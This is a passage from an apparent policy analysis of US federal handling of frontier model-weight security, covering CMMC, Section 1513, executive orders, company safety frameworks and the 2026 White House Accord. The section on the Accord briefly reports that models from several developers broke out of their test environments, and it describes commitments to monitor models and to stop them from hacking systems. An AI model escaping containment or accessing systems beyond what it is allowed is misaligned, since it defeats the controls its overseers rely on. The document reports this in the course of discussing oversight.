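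The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small companies, estimated that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. If the two figures describe comparable firms, the outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the total. The suspension removes this independent check, but the other two thirds of the cost would remain because contractors still have to meet the NIST standard and assess themselves against it.

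### The review and the scheme's defenders

The Pentagon gave a new task force 60 days to review the program and asked companies for comments by August 14. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that the Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, totaling more than 10,000 pages, and held meetings around the country that drew more than 3,000 people. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform.

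This support is weaker than it sounds, because the respondents chose to write in and many of them pay for compliance. The request's questions also favored reform, since they included how to use existing commercial security and "self-attestation capabilities", according to a notice by the SBA Office of Advocacy. One might therefore have expected a larger majority.

Davies argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment only records a company's defenses on the day of the visit. A yearly audit of a developer against RAND's SL3 list would have the same limit, so the objection matters for any graded scheme. Davies wanted continuous checks instead. Congress had asked for continuous monitoring in the AI framework, so this change to CMMC could also serve AI security.

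Companies also complained that Pentagon offices label sensitive information inconsistently. A contractor may therefore not know which data it has to protect, even though the controls are settled. This problem would be harder under an AI framework, because somebody would have to decide how dangerous each model is, and developers release new models several times a year.

Universities, which do a good deal of defense research, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

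CMMC also has defenders. Matthew Travis runs the Cyber AB, the body that accredits the outside assessors. In *Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden RFI*, he argued that nothing can replace third-party verification and that defense companies had already tried assessing themselves, without success. The Cyber AB has an interest in the outcome, but the point about self-assessment doesn't depend on who makes it, because a company that fails its own assessment could lose a contract. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, similarly wrote in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

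The assessors had asked how anyone would prove that contractors follow federal policy, and Davies conceded that the Pentagon still had to solve this. It would be a larger problem for frontier AI, because a developer that overstates its defenses may lose a model that nobody can get back, which is worse than a contractor putting some government documents at risk.

### What the Pentagon has delivered

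Neither the framework that Congress ordered in Section 1513 nor the update due on June 16 is public. The Pentagon may have met the deadline, because it owed the update to congressional committees and had no duty to publish it. Shortly after June 16, *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, said that the deadline had passed and that the important question was what the framework would do.

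Congress gave the Pentagon firmer deadlines for its own systems. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, a deadline that also fell on June 16. The policy must cover tampering, data leaks, supply chain attacks and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but Congress did not ask for security levels or say which attackers the defenses should stop.

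A review of the Pentagon's AI security practices was due to Congress by August 31. It had to identify gaps in existing measures and any further legal authority or money the department needed. That list would be strong evidence on whether a lack of authority or money is holding back the adoption of security levels. Neither the policy nor the review is public.

Congress had a chance to press the matter in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The House cyber subcommittee's draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. It also has a Section 1513, but that section concerns autonomous weapons. The committee's summary lists no change to the 2025 provision. Basumallik and colleagues, who discussed both chambers' drafts in July,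 mention none either.

Progress on the bill was slow. The Senate failed on July 14 to end debate on whether to take up its version, and the House passed its own by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

The Senate committee's bill would create CMMC grants of up to $100,000 to help small and new contractors pay for outside assessments at Level 2, with a total of $50 million, according to iQuasar's *Senate NDAA Proposes a CMMC Grant Program*. That would fund 500 grants of the maximum size, each covering about a sixth of the SBA's cost estimate for a certified firm. The committee approved the bill in June, a month before the Pentagon suspended the assessments. Senators and Pentagon officials evidently agreed that the assessments cost too much, but the senators wanted to subsidize them, while the Pentagon stopped requiring them.

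### Implications for the explanations

Section 1513 is strong evidence against the view that deregulation ruled out graded security altogether, because a Republican Congress passed it and President Trump signed it in the first year of a deregulatory administration. It is weaker evidence for the explanation based on legal authority, since buyers routinely set conditions for suppliers, and a person can support the provision and still oppose a rule for every frontier developer.

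Doubt about whether RAND's five security levels were ready may also have shaped the text. Congress had those levels available but left both the number of levels and the controls to the Pentagon. A cautious legislature would do this with benchmarks that their own developers called preliminary, but Congress also often writes technical law this way. Basumallik and colleagues note, about a neighboring section on AI testing, that standards written into a statute can quickly go out of date and are then difficult to change. The omission is therefore fairly weak evidence of what lawmakers thought of RAND's scale.

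CMMC met the kind of opposition that the burden explanation predicts. But the objections were mainly about money, paperwork and the shortage of assessors, rather than clearances, isolated facilities or limits on foreign staff. The suspension therefore does little to support the part of the explanation that rests on fear of classification-like burdens.

The cost figures also do not transfer easily to frontier developers. An expense of $593,800 can push a small machine shop out of defense work, but it is less than 1 percent of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The higher RAND levels would cost far more than CMMC. The 200-person security team that SL3 could require of a large developer would alone cost many times the SBA's figure every year. That may be a good reason to object to SL3, but it is a separate argument, which the Pentagon did not make when it suspended CMMC.

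The administration does not seem to object to outside checks in principle, either. Two months after the suspension, it signed the White House Accord, whose voluntary commitments include audits that the six companies can easily afford. An official could consistently want auditors at OpenAI while wanting fewer at small parts suppliers.

The suspension removed the outside assessments that the AI framework could most easily have used, and put the officials who might have to restore them under orders to reduce the burden on contractors. This does not show that the drive to cut compliance costs has stalled the framework. The update to Congress was due almost four weeks before the suspension, so the suspension cannot explain any delay up to that point. Congress also required an extension of existing schemes only as far as feasible, so the Pentagon can build on NIST's guidance without waiting for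 CMMC.

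## Official statements: deregulation as the stated reason

When the Trump administration removed AI rules in 2025, it usually argued that regulation slows innovation. In its main public explanations, it never described protecting model weights as a burden to remove, and it later explicitly named the theft of American AI as a concern. Its preference for deregulation therefore explains fairly well why it chose voluntary measures against theft, but is not evidence that officials considered security levels and rejected them.

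### The reasons given in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The AI order was 59th in a list of 78 orders and memoranda. Trump justified revoking the whole list with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation. He gave no reason specific to AI, so the text gives almost no evidence of why he ended the order's requirement to report on weight security.

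Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. National security was one of the purposes of that dominance, so a reviewer could have argued for keeping the reports on weights. The law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025) that Trump had not specified which existing policies were barriers.

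The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) was more direct. It called Biden's order dangerous and complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". Those requirements included the duty to report on weight security, but the White House did not single it out.

In May 2025 BIS said it was dropping the diffusion rule because the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. BIS did not mention model weights, although the rule contained the first export controls on them, as the law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025). In the same announcement BIS promised a replacement rule and warned companies about Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips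 to train Chinese models, and the diversion of chips through suppliers. The agency evidently still supported export controls but objected to this version of them.

Trump revoked Biden's order on federal data center sites in a single sentence of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), signed on July 23. He gave no specific reason for the revocation, but the new order's general aim was to ease regulatory burdens on data centers. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), blamed Biden for "pages of DEI and climate requirements". It did not mention Biden's security requirements, which were also revoked. Under the new order the Pentagon can still lease land on military bases, subject to "security and force protection considerations", but that phrase probably refers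 more to protecting the base than to protecting a developer's weights.

### How to read the silence about weights

The administration removed provisions on weight security or site security three times in 2025. Each time, they were a small part of a much larger text that it disliked for other reasons. The simplest reading is that senior officials were not thinking about them. An official who wants to repeal climate rules for data centers may not check whether the same document contains a useful provision against espionage.

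Some officials may have objected to the security provisions but not said so because few voters would welcome less protection against Chinese intelligence. Published reasons can't show whether this happened, because officials write them to persuade. Internal memos from the reviews Trump ordered would be much better evidence.

Government lawyers checked for at least one side effect of revoking Biden's AI order. That order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking and allowed the government to block hackers' property. In March 2025, the White House sent Congress a routine legal notice that the emergency remained in effect. The government therefore kept a power it could in principle use against someone who stole model weights, but it no longer required developers to report how they would prevent such a theft.

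Wanting to repeal one rule does not necessarily mean opposing a new one. An official could believe that Biden's reporting requirement was a waste of time and still think developers should meet SL3. The administration's later proposals on security are therefore more informative than its reasons for the repeal, because it could have used them to restore something like the weight provisions if it had dropped them by accident.

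### Theft and security in the AI Action Plan

The administration had a good opportunity to adopt graded security levels for model weights in July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a section against red tape, in which the White House complained that Biden's AI order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection is more specific than the ones in January. A duty to report on weight security is fairly light, but it is a natural first step toward a rule on weight security, and the White House objected to the regulation that such steps might lead to.

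In the Plan's short passage on theft, the White House called it essential to address "security risks to American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". It recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. Steptoe observed in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that this came shortly after criminal charges over alleged theft. The White House identified the right threats, since insiders are what separates SL3 from SL2, but it proposed no minimum level of protection and no deadline.

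Its requirements were much stricter for data centers for military and intelligence use, which had to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is very close to RAND's definition of OC5, the attackers that SL5 should stop. Officials therefore accepted the central idea of an attacker-calibrated standard about fourteen months after RAND published its scale, and asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to write matching technical standards.

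However, the White House justified this recommendation by the sensitivity of the government's data, not by the value of the weights. The recommendation also covers only the places where the government runs models. The Plan offered only cooperation on protecting the developer's own copy.

Crossan, Franco and colleagues noted in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the White House found standards, security and restrictions appropriate in some areas, despite its emphasis on reducing regulation. The table compares how the White House treated theft and several other concerns.

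| Concern | Recommendation in the Plan | Effect on private organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from AI developers | Agencies should work with leading developers on protection | None required |
| Attacks on military and intelligence data centers | New technical standards | Probably binding on those who build or run such centers for the government |
| Foreign equipment in AI infrastructure | Keep out technology from foreign adversaries | Probably binding, through rules on suppliers |
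| Political bias in models | Agencies should buy only from developers whose models are "objective" | A condition for government contracts |
| Orders for dangerous genetic material | Federally funded institutions must use suppliers that screen orders and customers | A condition for research funding, with enforcement |
| Smuggling of advanced chips | Stronger enforcement of export controls | Binding, under existing export law |

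Deregulation alone does not explain this pattern. The White House wanted enforcement for genetic material "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and it wanted to use the government's purchasing power to address political bias. It could have used that purchasing power for weight security too by adding a sentence. Congress took roughly that approach five months later in Section 1513.

One can reasonably defend treating theft differently, because a developer already has a commercial reason to protect its weights, while a company that sells genetic material gains little from turning customers away. But the White House did not address the harm a stolen model could do to people outside the company that developed it.

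### What agencies did with the Plan

NIST took up the recommendation on high-security data centers. *Artificial Intelligence Update*, its slides from March 2026, lists the new standards among its tasks. That July, NIST held a two-day online workshop on the subject, announced in *Securing AI Data Center*, and published a first draft of technical guidance with CAISI, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*.

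A legal alert from the firm Wiley, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), describes the draft as carrying out the Plan's call for standards. The draft analyzes threats and gaps in the security of data centers built for AI, including those that train models, so it may be more useful to frontier developers than the Plan's recommendation, which concerned only military and intelligence use.

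The draft guidance from NIST and CAISI is still a long way from a federal requirement. NIST guidance normally binds a private company only when a law, regulation or contract adopts it, as CMMC does with NIST's guidance on sensitive information. According to Wiley's alert, NIST and CAISI proposed "basic security recommendations", which is modest for guidance that should eventually protect against the most capable states, and the first draft took them a year. Still, an official who wanted to require more security in 2027 would have a better technical starting point than Biden's officials had in 2024.

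### The order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump addressed state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and called for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of 50 state ones. He argued that a patchwork of laws was hard on start-ups, that some states forced ideological bias into models, and that some state laws illegally regulated activity outside the state.

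Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the most onerous state laws, including at least those that make models alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. None of these instructions describes a duty to secure model weights as onerous.

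But Trump did not ask for such a duty either. He wanted the national framework to protect children, copyrights and communities and to prevent censorship, but did not include model theft. A single national standard would have been an obvious place to address weight security, especially for an administration that objected mainly to having 50 different rules.

One week later, Trump signed the defense act that contains Section 1513. Presidents sign defense acts for many reasons, but the White House evidently did not object to the provision strongly enough to block the act.

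A legal challenge to Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on July 6, 2026, could show whether the administration objects to weight-security rules themselves. From January 2027, the act will require large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. If the Justice Department challenged that requirement in court as too burdensome, it would be clear evidence of such an objection. A lawsuit against only the act's transparency requirements would suggest that the administration has no such objection.

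### Executive Order 14409

Trump came closest to addressing weight theft directly in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026. He repeated that his administration refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but he also made it federal policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Frontier model weights fit that description.

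The rest of the order does little to apply this policy to developers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's own systems, including through binding directives for civilian agencies. He told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which would cover a thief who used AI agents to steal weights. He asked developers only to cooperate voluntarily before they release their strongest models. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), that the order imposes no obligations on developers and leaves most key terms undefined.

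Even the order's cybersecurity and insider-risk terms may not apply to the developer's own defenses. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads them as protections for companies that give the government access to their models. On that reading, officials would have to protect a model while they tested it, but the company would have no duty to protect its own copy. This is understandable as a way to persuade companies to take part, but it does little for weight security, because the government would have access only briefly, while the developer keeps its copy for much longer.

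One part of the order could still help answer a question RAND left open, which models need which level under a graded standard. Trump told agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". An agency could later assign a security level to that category. The category would be crude, because it depends only on cyber capability and would miss a model whose main danger was biological. The public might also never learn the threshold, because the test is classified.

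### Why the licensing clause does not rule out a standard

Trump added in Section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This does not rule out mandatory security levels, because a security standard is not a license.

A security standard specifies how a company should protect what it already has, while a license is permission the company needs before it can do something. An agency could require all frontier developers to meet SL3, inspect them once a year and fine those that fell short, without deciding which models they may train or release.

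An agency could erase this distinction through how it enforced the standard. If it barred developers from releasing a model until an auditor had certified their security at SL3, the certificate would work as preclearance. Banning the training of large models in any building below SL4 would similarly amount to requiring a permit for development. Section 3 does not authorize rules like these. Enforcing the standard through yearly inspections and fines would preserve the distinction.

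The clause is also narrower than some summaries suggest. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) applies it to the whole order, but the signed text limits it to "this section". Under the clause, Section 3 does not create a power to license, but agencies can still use powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a license for Anthropic's models.

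Even so, Section 3 gives an agency no authority to impose security levels, so the agency would have to find that authority elsewhere. The clause probably matters more politically than legally. An official who proposed compulsory levels in the summer of 2026 would have known that the President had just chosen a voluntary framework and made a point of reassuring companies about licensing.

Levi and colleagues nevertheless thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. They also warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts. If so, the government could use the unpublished framework to press developers on security without a formal rule.

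### The President's statements in autumn 2026

On September 14 Trump was still calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On September 29, the day of the White House Accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI. According to Basu, he described the Accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu also noted that the Accord's text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

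By early November Trump sounded more open to limits. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone about the risks changed much more during the autumn than his view of regulation did.

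These remarks were about AI risk and regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about security levels. Someone who considers the risk of human extinction from AI a hoax could still want to keep Chinese spies out of OpenAI. Trump's condition for guardrails arguably favors weight security over most other AI rules, because a stolen model would immediately help China catch up. But the strict limits on researchers' access at SL3 and above could slow American developers, so he could reasonably use the same condition to oppose the higher levels.

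Some writers outside the government have made the security argument without waiting for the President's view of regulation to change. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued on November 30 that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The administration had already accepted that responsibility in principle, in both the Action Plan and Executive Order 14409. Judging by its statements, it has been much less willing to take the decision away from the companies.

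## Studies of company conduct: voluntary commitments in place of rules

Since July 2023, AI companies have promised the White House that they will protect their model weights, and two leading developers now refer to RAND's levels in their safety policies. Officials who wanted to leave security to the companies could therefore point to these commitments. But the companies can change their policies at any time, and outsiders have little evidence of how well the companies follow them.

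### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights through cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and limits on which staff could access them. The companies did not specify any type of attacker other than insiders.

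Read literally, the promise also covered only future models, not weights the companies already had. The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it would not have bound a company that never caught up with GPT-4. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's current best.

In May 2024, shortly before RAND published its scale, an international group of companies made a similar promise about weights at an AI summit in Seoul. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes the dangerous model abilities that would lead it to add safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one.

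### Which frameworks use RAND's levels

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both refer to RAND's scale in their frameworks. They also link a model's abilities to the security it needs, which RAND had left for others to work out.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a recommended security level to its framework for each "critical capability level", a point at which a model could do severe harm without more safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026) raised the company's standard for misuse risks to Security Level 2+. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this level as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

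Those are roughly the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Google DeepMind is starting from the much shorter list of controls in SL2. Whether the result would meet SL3 depends on what the company has added, such as whether it has stopped researchers from making their own copies of the weights.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction on its most demanding promises. An earlier version of its policy, reproduced in ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, required the company to protect a model's weights against theft by non-state attackers once the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

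Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24 (Anthropic 2026). The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI reports that Anthropic considers some of its old commitments sensible only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind less careful rivals. A RAND security level is among the measures that now depend on what rivals do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the recommendations for industry include SL4 and protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

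Anthropic kept its protections against non-state attackers for its own models, and Mowshowitz reports that they must now cover insiders too. But the company made its promise about intelligence agencies conditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

An unofficial summary of the February announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists two relevant reasons. The first is that the federal government had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The second is that Anthropic doubted it could meet the higher requirements alone, citing RAND's 2024 judgment that developers would need government help. That judgment concerned SL5, however, so it is a weaker reason for making SL4 conditional.

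The argument about rivals has some merit. If five companies have similar models, a foreign intelligence service will probably attack the one with the weakest defenses, so SL4 at one company would do little for the public while the other four stayed at SL2. It would matter a good deal, though, if that company had the best model. The argument also supports a legal rule, because requiring SL4 of every company would solve the problem for a developer that would accept it if its competitors did.

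Companies can make such changes without anyone's permission. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve policies, all of which provide for updates. Updating is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it means that officials may rely on a policy that the company replaces a month later.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments

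*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the 2023 promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company scored a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

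Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The two disagreed mainly because of vague wording in the commitments and differences in how much the companies had published.

Three indicators concerned weights: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for them, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on who could access them.

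| Company | Weight-security indicators met (of 3) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 80% |
| Google | 1 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 2 | 73% |
| Amazon | 1 | 67% |
| Meta | 0 | 67% |
| Nvidia | 0 | 50% |
| Nine others | 0 | 13% to 53% |

The average score for weight security was 17 percent, the lowest of the eight commitments. The paper gives 22.9 percent in one paragraph, but that doesn't match the individual scores. Wang and colleagues gave three companies two points each and eleven companies none, which leaves at most one point each for Google and Amazon. The total is therefore at most eight of a possible 48 points, or 17 percent.

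Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk program, even though insiders were the only attackers the companies had named in their promise. OpenAI and Microsoft earned their points by describing a secure research environment and access controls.

The average of 17 percent understates how well frontier developers did. Several of the 16 companies mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to protect. Meta's flagship Llama models were free to download, so its score of zero isn't surprising. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 44 percent (eight points out of 18).

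### Why public documents are a poor measure

A company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the companies had never promised to publish their security practices. But they argued that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, others could probably disclose more without helping a thief. This argument is convincing for basic facts, such as whether an insider program exists, but much less so for the details that separate RAND's levels, such as how much data can leave a server or which alarms the security team watches.

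The scores could also be too generous. A company could get a point for describing its access controls even if they were easy to get around. The three indicators don't take the attacker into account, so a company could in principle meet all of them while operating at SL2 or lower. Even if every company had scored 100 percent, officials would not have known whether any of them could stop a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

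The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company that already protected its weights in 2022 would have scored just as well. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, about six months after making a commitment, what they had done to meet it, and that commitments specify what evidence would count as success. A promise to reach SL3 by a certain date would specify this far better than a promise to invest in cybersecurity.

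### Newer assessments

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined what companies had promised. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how each company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs that process. Many of the criteria came from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word.

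That finding should also worry legislators, because some new laws refer to these frameworks. A statute that requires a company to follow its own framework imposes a vague duty if the framework is vague.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) compares voluntary commitments with other ways of governing AI on six dimensions of institutional design. It rates the commitments as failing on four dimensions and strained on the other two. It rates the International Atomic Energy Agency, which it uses as an analogy, as "adequate" or "strong" on four and "strained" on two. These ratings are judgments, so they are weaker evidence than a count of documented practices.

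The paper also argues that competition weakens commitments, since a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more. Anthropic's revision in February fits that argument well, but Google DeepMind's decision to raise its security standard in April does not. With only two cases, it is hard to say which is typical.

None of these studies tested a company's defenses, which would require access to confidential material. The central proposal of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is to give outside auditors "deep, secure access to non-public information" so that they can check both a developer's practices and whether its security claims are true. Such an auditor could examine the insider program, try to extract the weights and publish only the result. This would largely answer the objection about secrecy, but auditors could not assess a company against a security level it had not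 chosen.

### What companies promised in the White House Accord

The Accord of September 29, 2026, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", includes a promise of outside audits. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI.

The companies committed to four layers of control but set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on December 3 the White House published deadlines the companies had agreed on with its AI task force.

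| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and keep them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work | First review meeting by January 31, 2027, as an aim |

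None of the four commitments, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), mentions theft of model weights. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They had in mind a model breaking out of its test environment, not an outsider stealing the weights. Mascellino connects this wording to recent cases in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken out in this way.

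Some of the same measures could help against theft. A company that closely monitors its models' connections to the internet may also notice someone copying the weights out. But it could satisfy all four commitments while letting hundreds of employees copy the weights. The companies promised less on weight security in 2026 than most of them had in 2023.

The companies could still choose to address weight security in the internal standards due in January, or at the regular meetings where they agreed to develop standards and best practices.

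### Critics of the Accord

Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the commitments. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, made the narrower criticism that the companies promised independent assessments without agreeing on who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about auditors, but the gap is real. It would be especially serious for attacker-calibrated security levels, which are already hard to audit.

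Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, so keeping the promise will be weak evidence that voluntary commitments change behavior. The Accord still has some value, since a public promise makes it more awkward to drop a practice later.

### Did officials think pledges were enough?

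In 2023 the Biden administration seems to have seen the voluntary commitments as a first step that wasn't enough on its own. The companies agreed to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force, and three months later Biden ordered developers to report how they protected their model weights.

The Trump administration has presented self-regulation as a better approach than rules. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. These statements are what one would expect if officials were relying on promises.

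Trump also gave reporters a practical reason, saying that models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That is a fair point about predicting a model's behavior, but it doesn't apply well to theft, because an inspector can check whether a company keeps its weights on isolated machines without understanding how the model reasons.

Some of those involved regarded the Accord as incomplete. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it "a start". The Accord's reference to future laws also suggests that it was seen as incomplete.

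Legislation also looked unlikely. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap, with Trump opposed to a new law and Congress at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the principles in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". In September 2026, a member of Congress who wanted security levels may have supported pledges only because nothing else was available.

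The executive branch had more room to act. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. In June, Trump instead ordered a voluntary framework for government access to models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the framework as the outcome of a White House meeting with the main developers in August. The administration had evidently considered something stronger before settling on cooperation. It appears to have had other options, although companies' objections or doubts about legal authority may have influenced its choice.

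If officials were counting on company promises to protect weights, a broken or weakened promise should also have increased the pressure for binding levels. Anthropic provided a good test in February 2026, when it made its promise on SL4 conditional and gave slow government action as one of its reasons. The stronger White House plans followed about ten weeks later, but Axios attributed them to a new class of models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos, that could find security flaws with extraordinary speed. There is little sign that officials noticed the change in Anthropic's promise.

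### Were the pledges enough?

The record gives no good reason to think that voluntary commitments can replace rules in protecting model weights from states. Anthropic, which has probably thought about the problem as much as any developer, says that some of the necessary measures make sense only if its rivals adopt them too. Google DeepMind's higher standard for misuse risks is aimed at insiders and non-state groups. xAI, also a frontier developer, never signed the 2023 commitments.

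The pledges look better against criminals and insiders. Both companies have publicly set themselves a standard for defending against these attackers, which no federal rule has required. Wang and colleagues recognized that voluntary policies also let companies try different approaches before the government fixes one in law. If Google DeepMind finds a cheaper way to stop insiders than the one in RAND's benchmark, a regulator could later adopt it.

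When Trump revoked the reporting duty, officials gave up the easiest way to find out whether the companies have reached the standards they set. Under that duty, developers would have described their defenses to the government and not to the public, which would have avoided the problem that limited Wang and colleagues. An administration that had decided to rely on the companies' promises about weights would have had a strong reason to keep it.

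## Statutes, budgets and staffing: which agency could set and enforce levels

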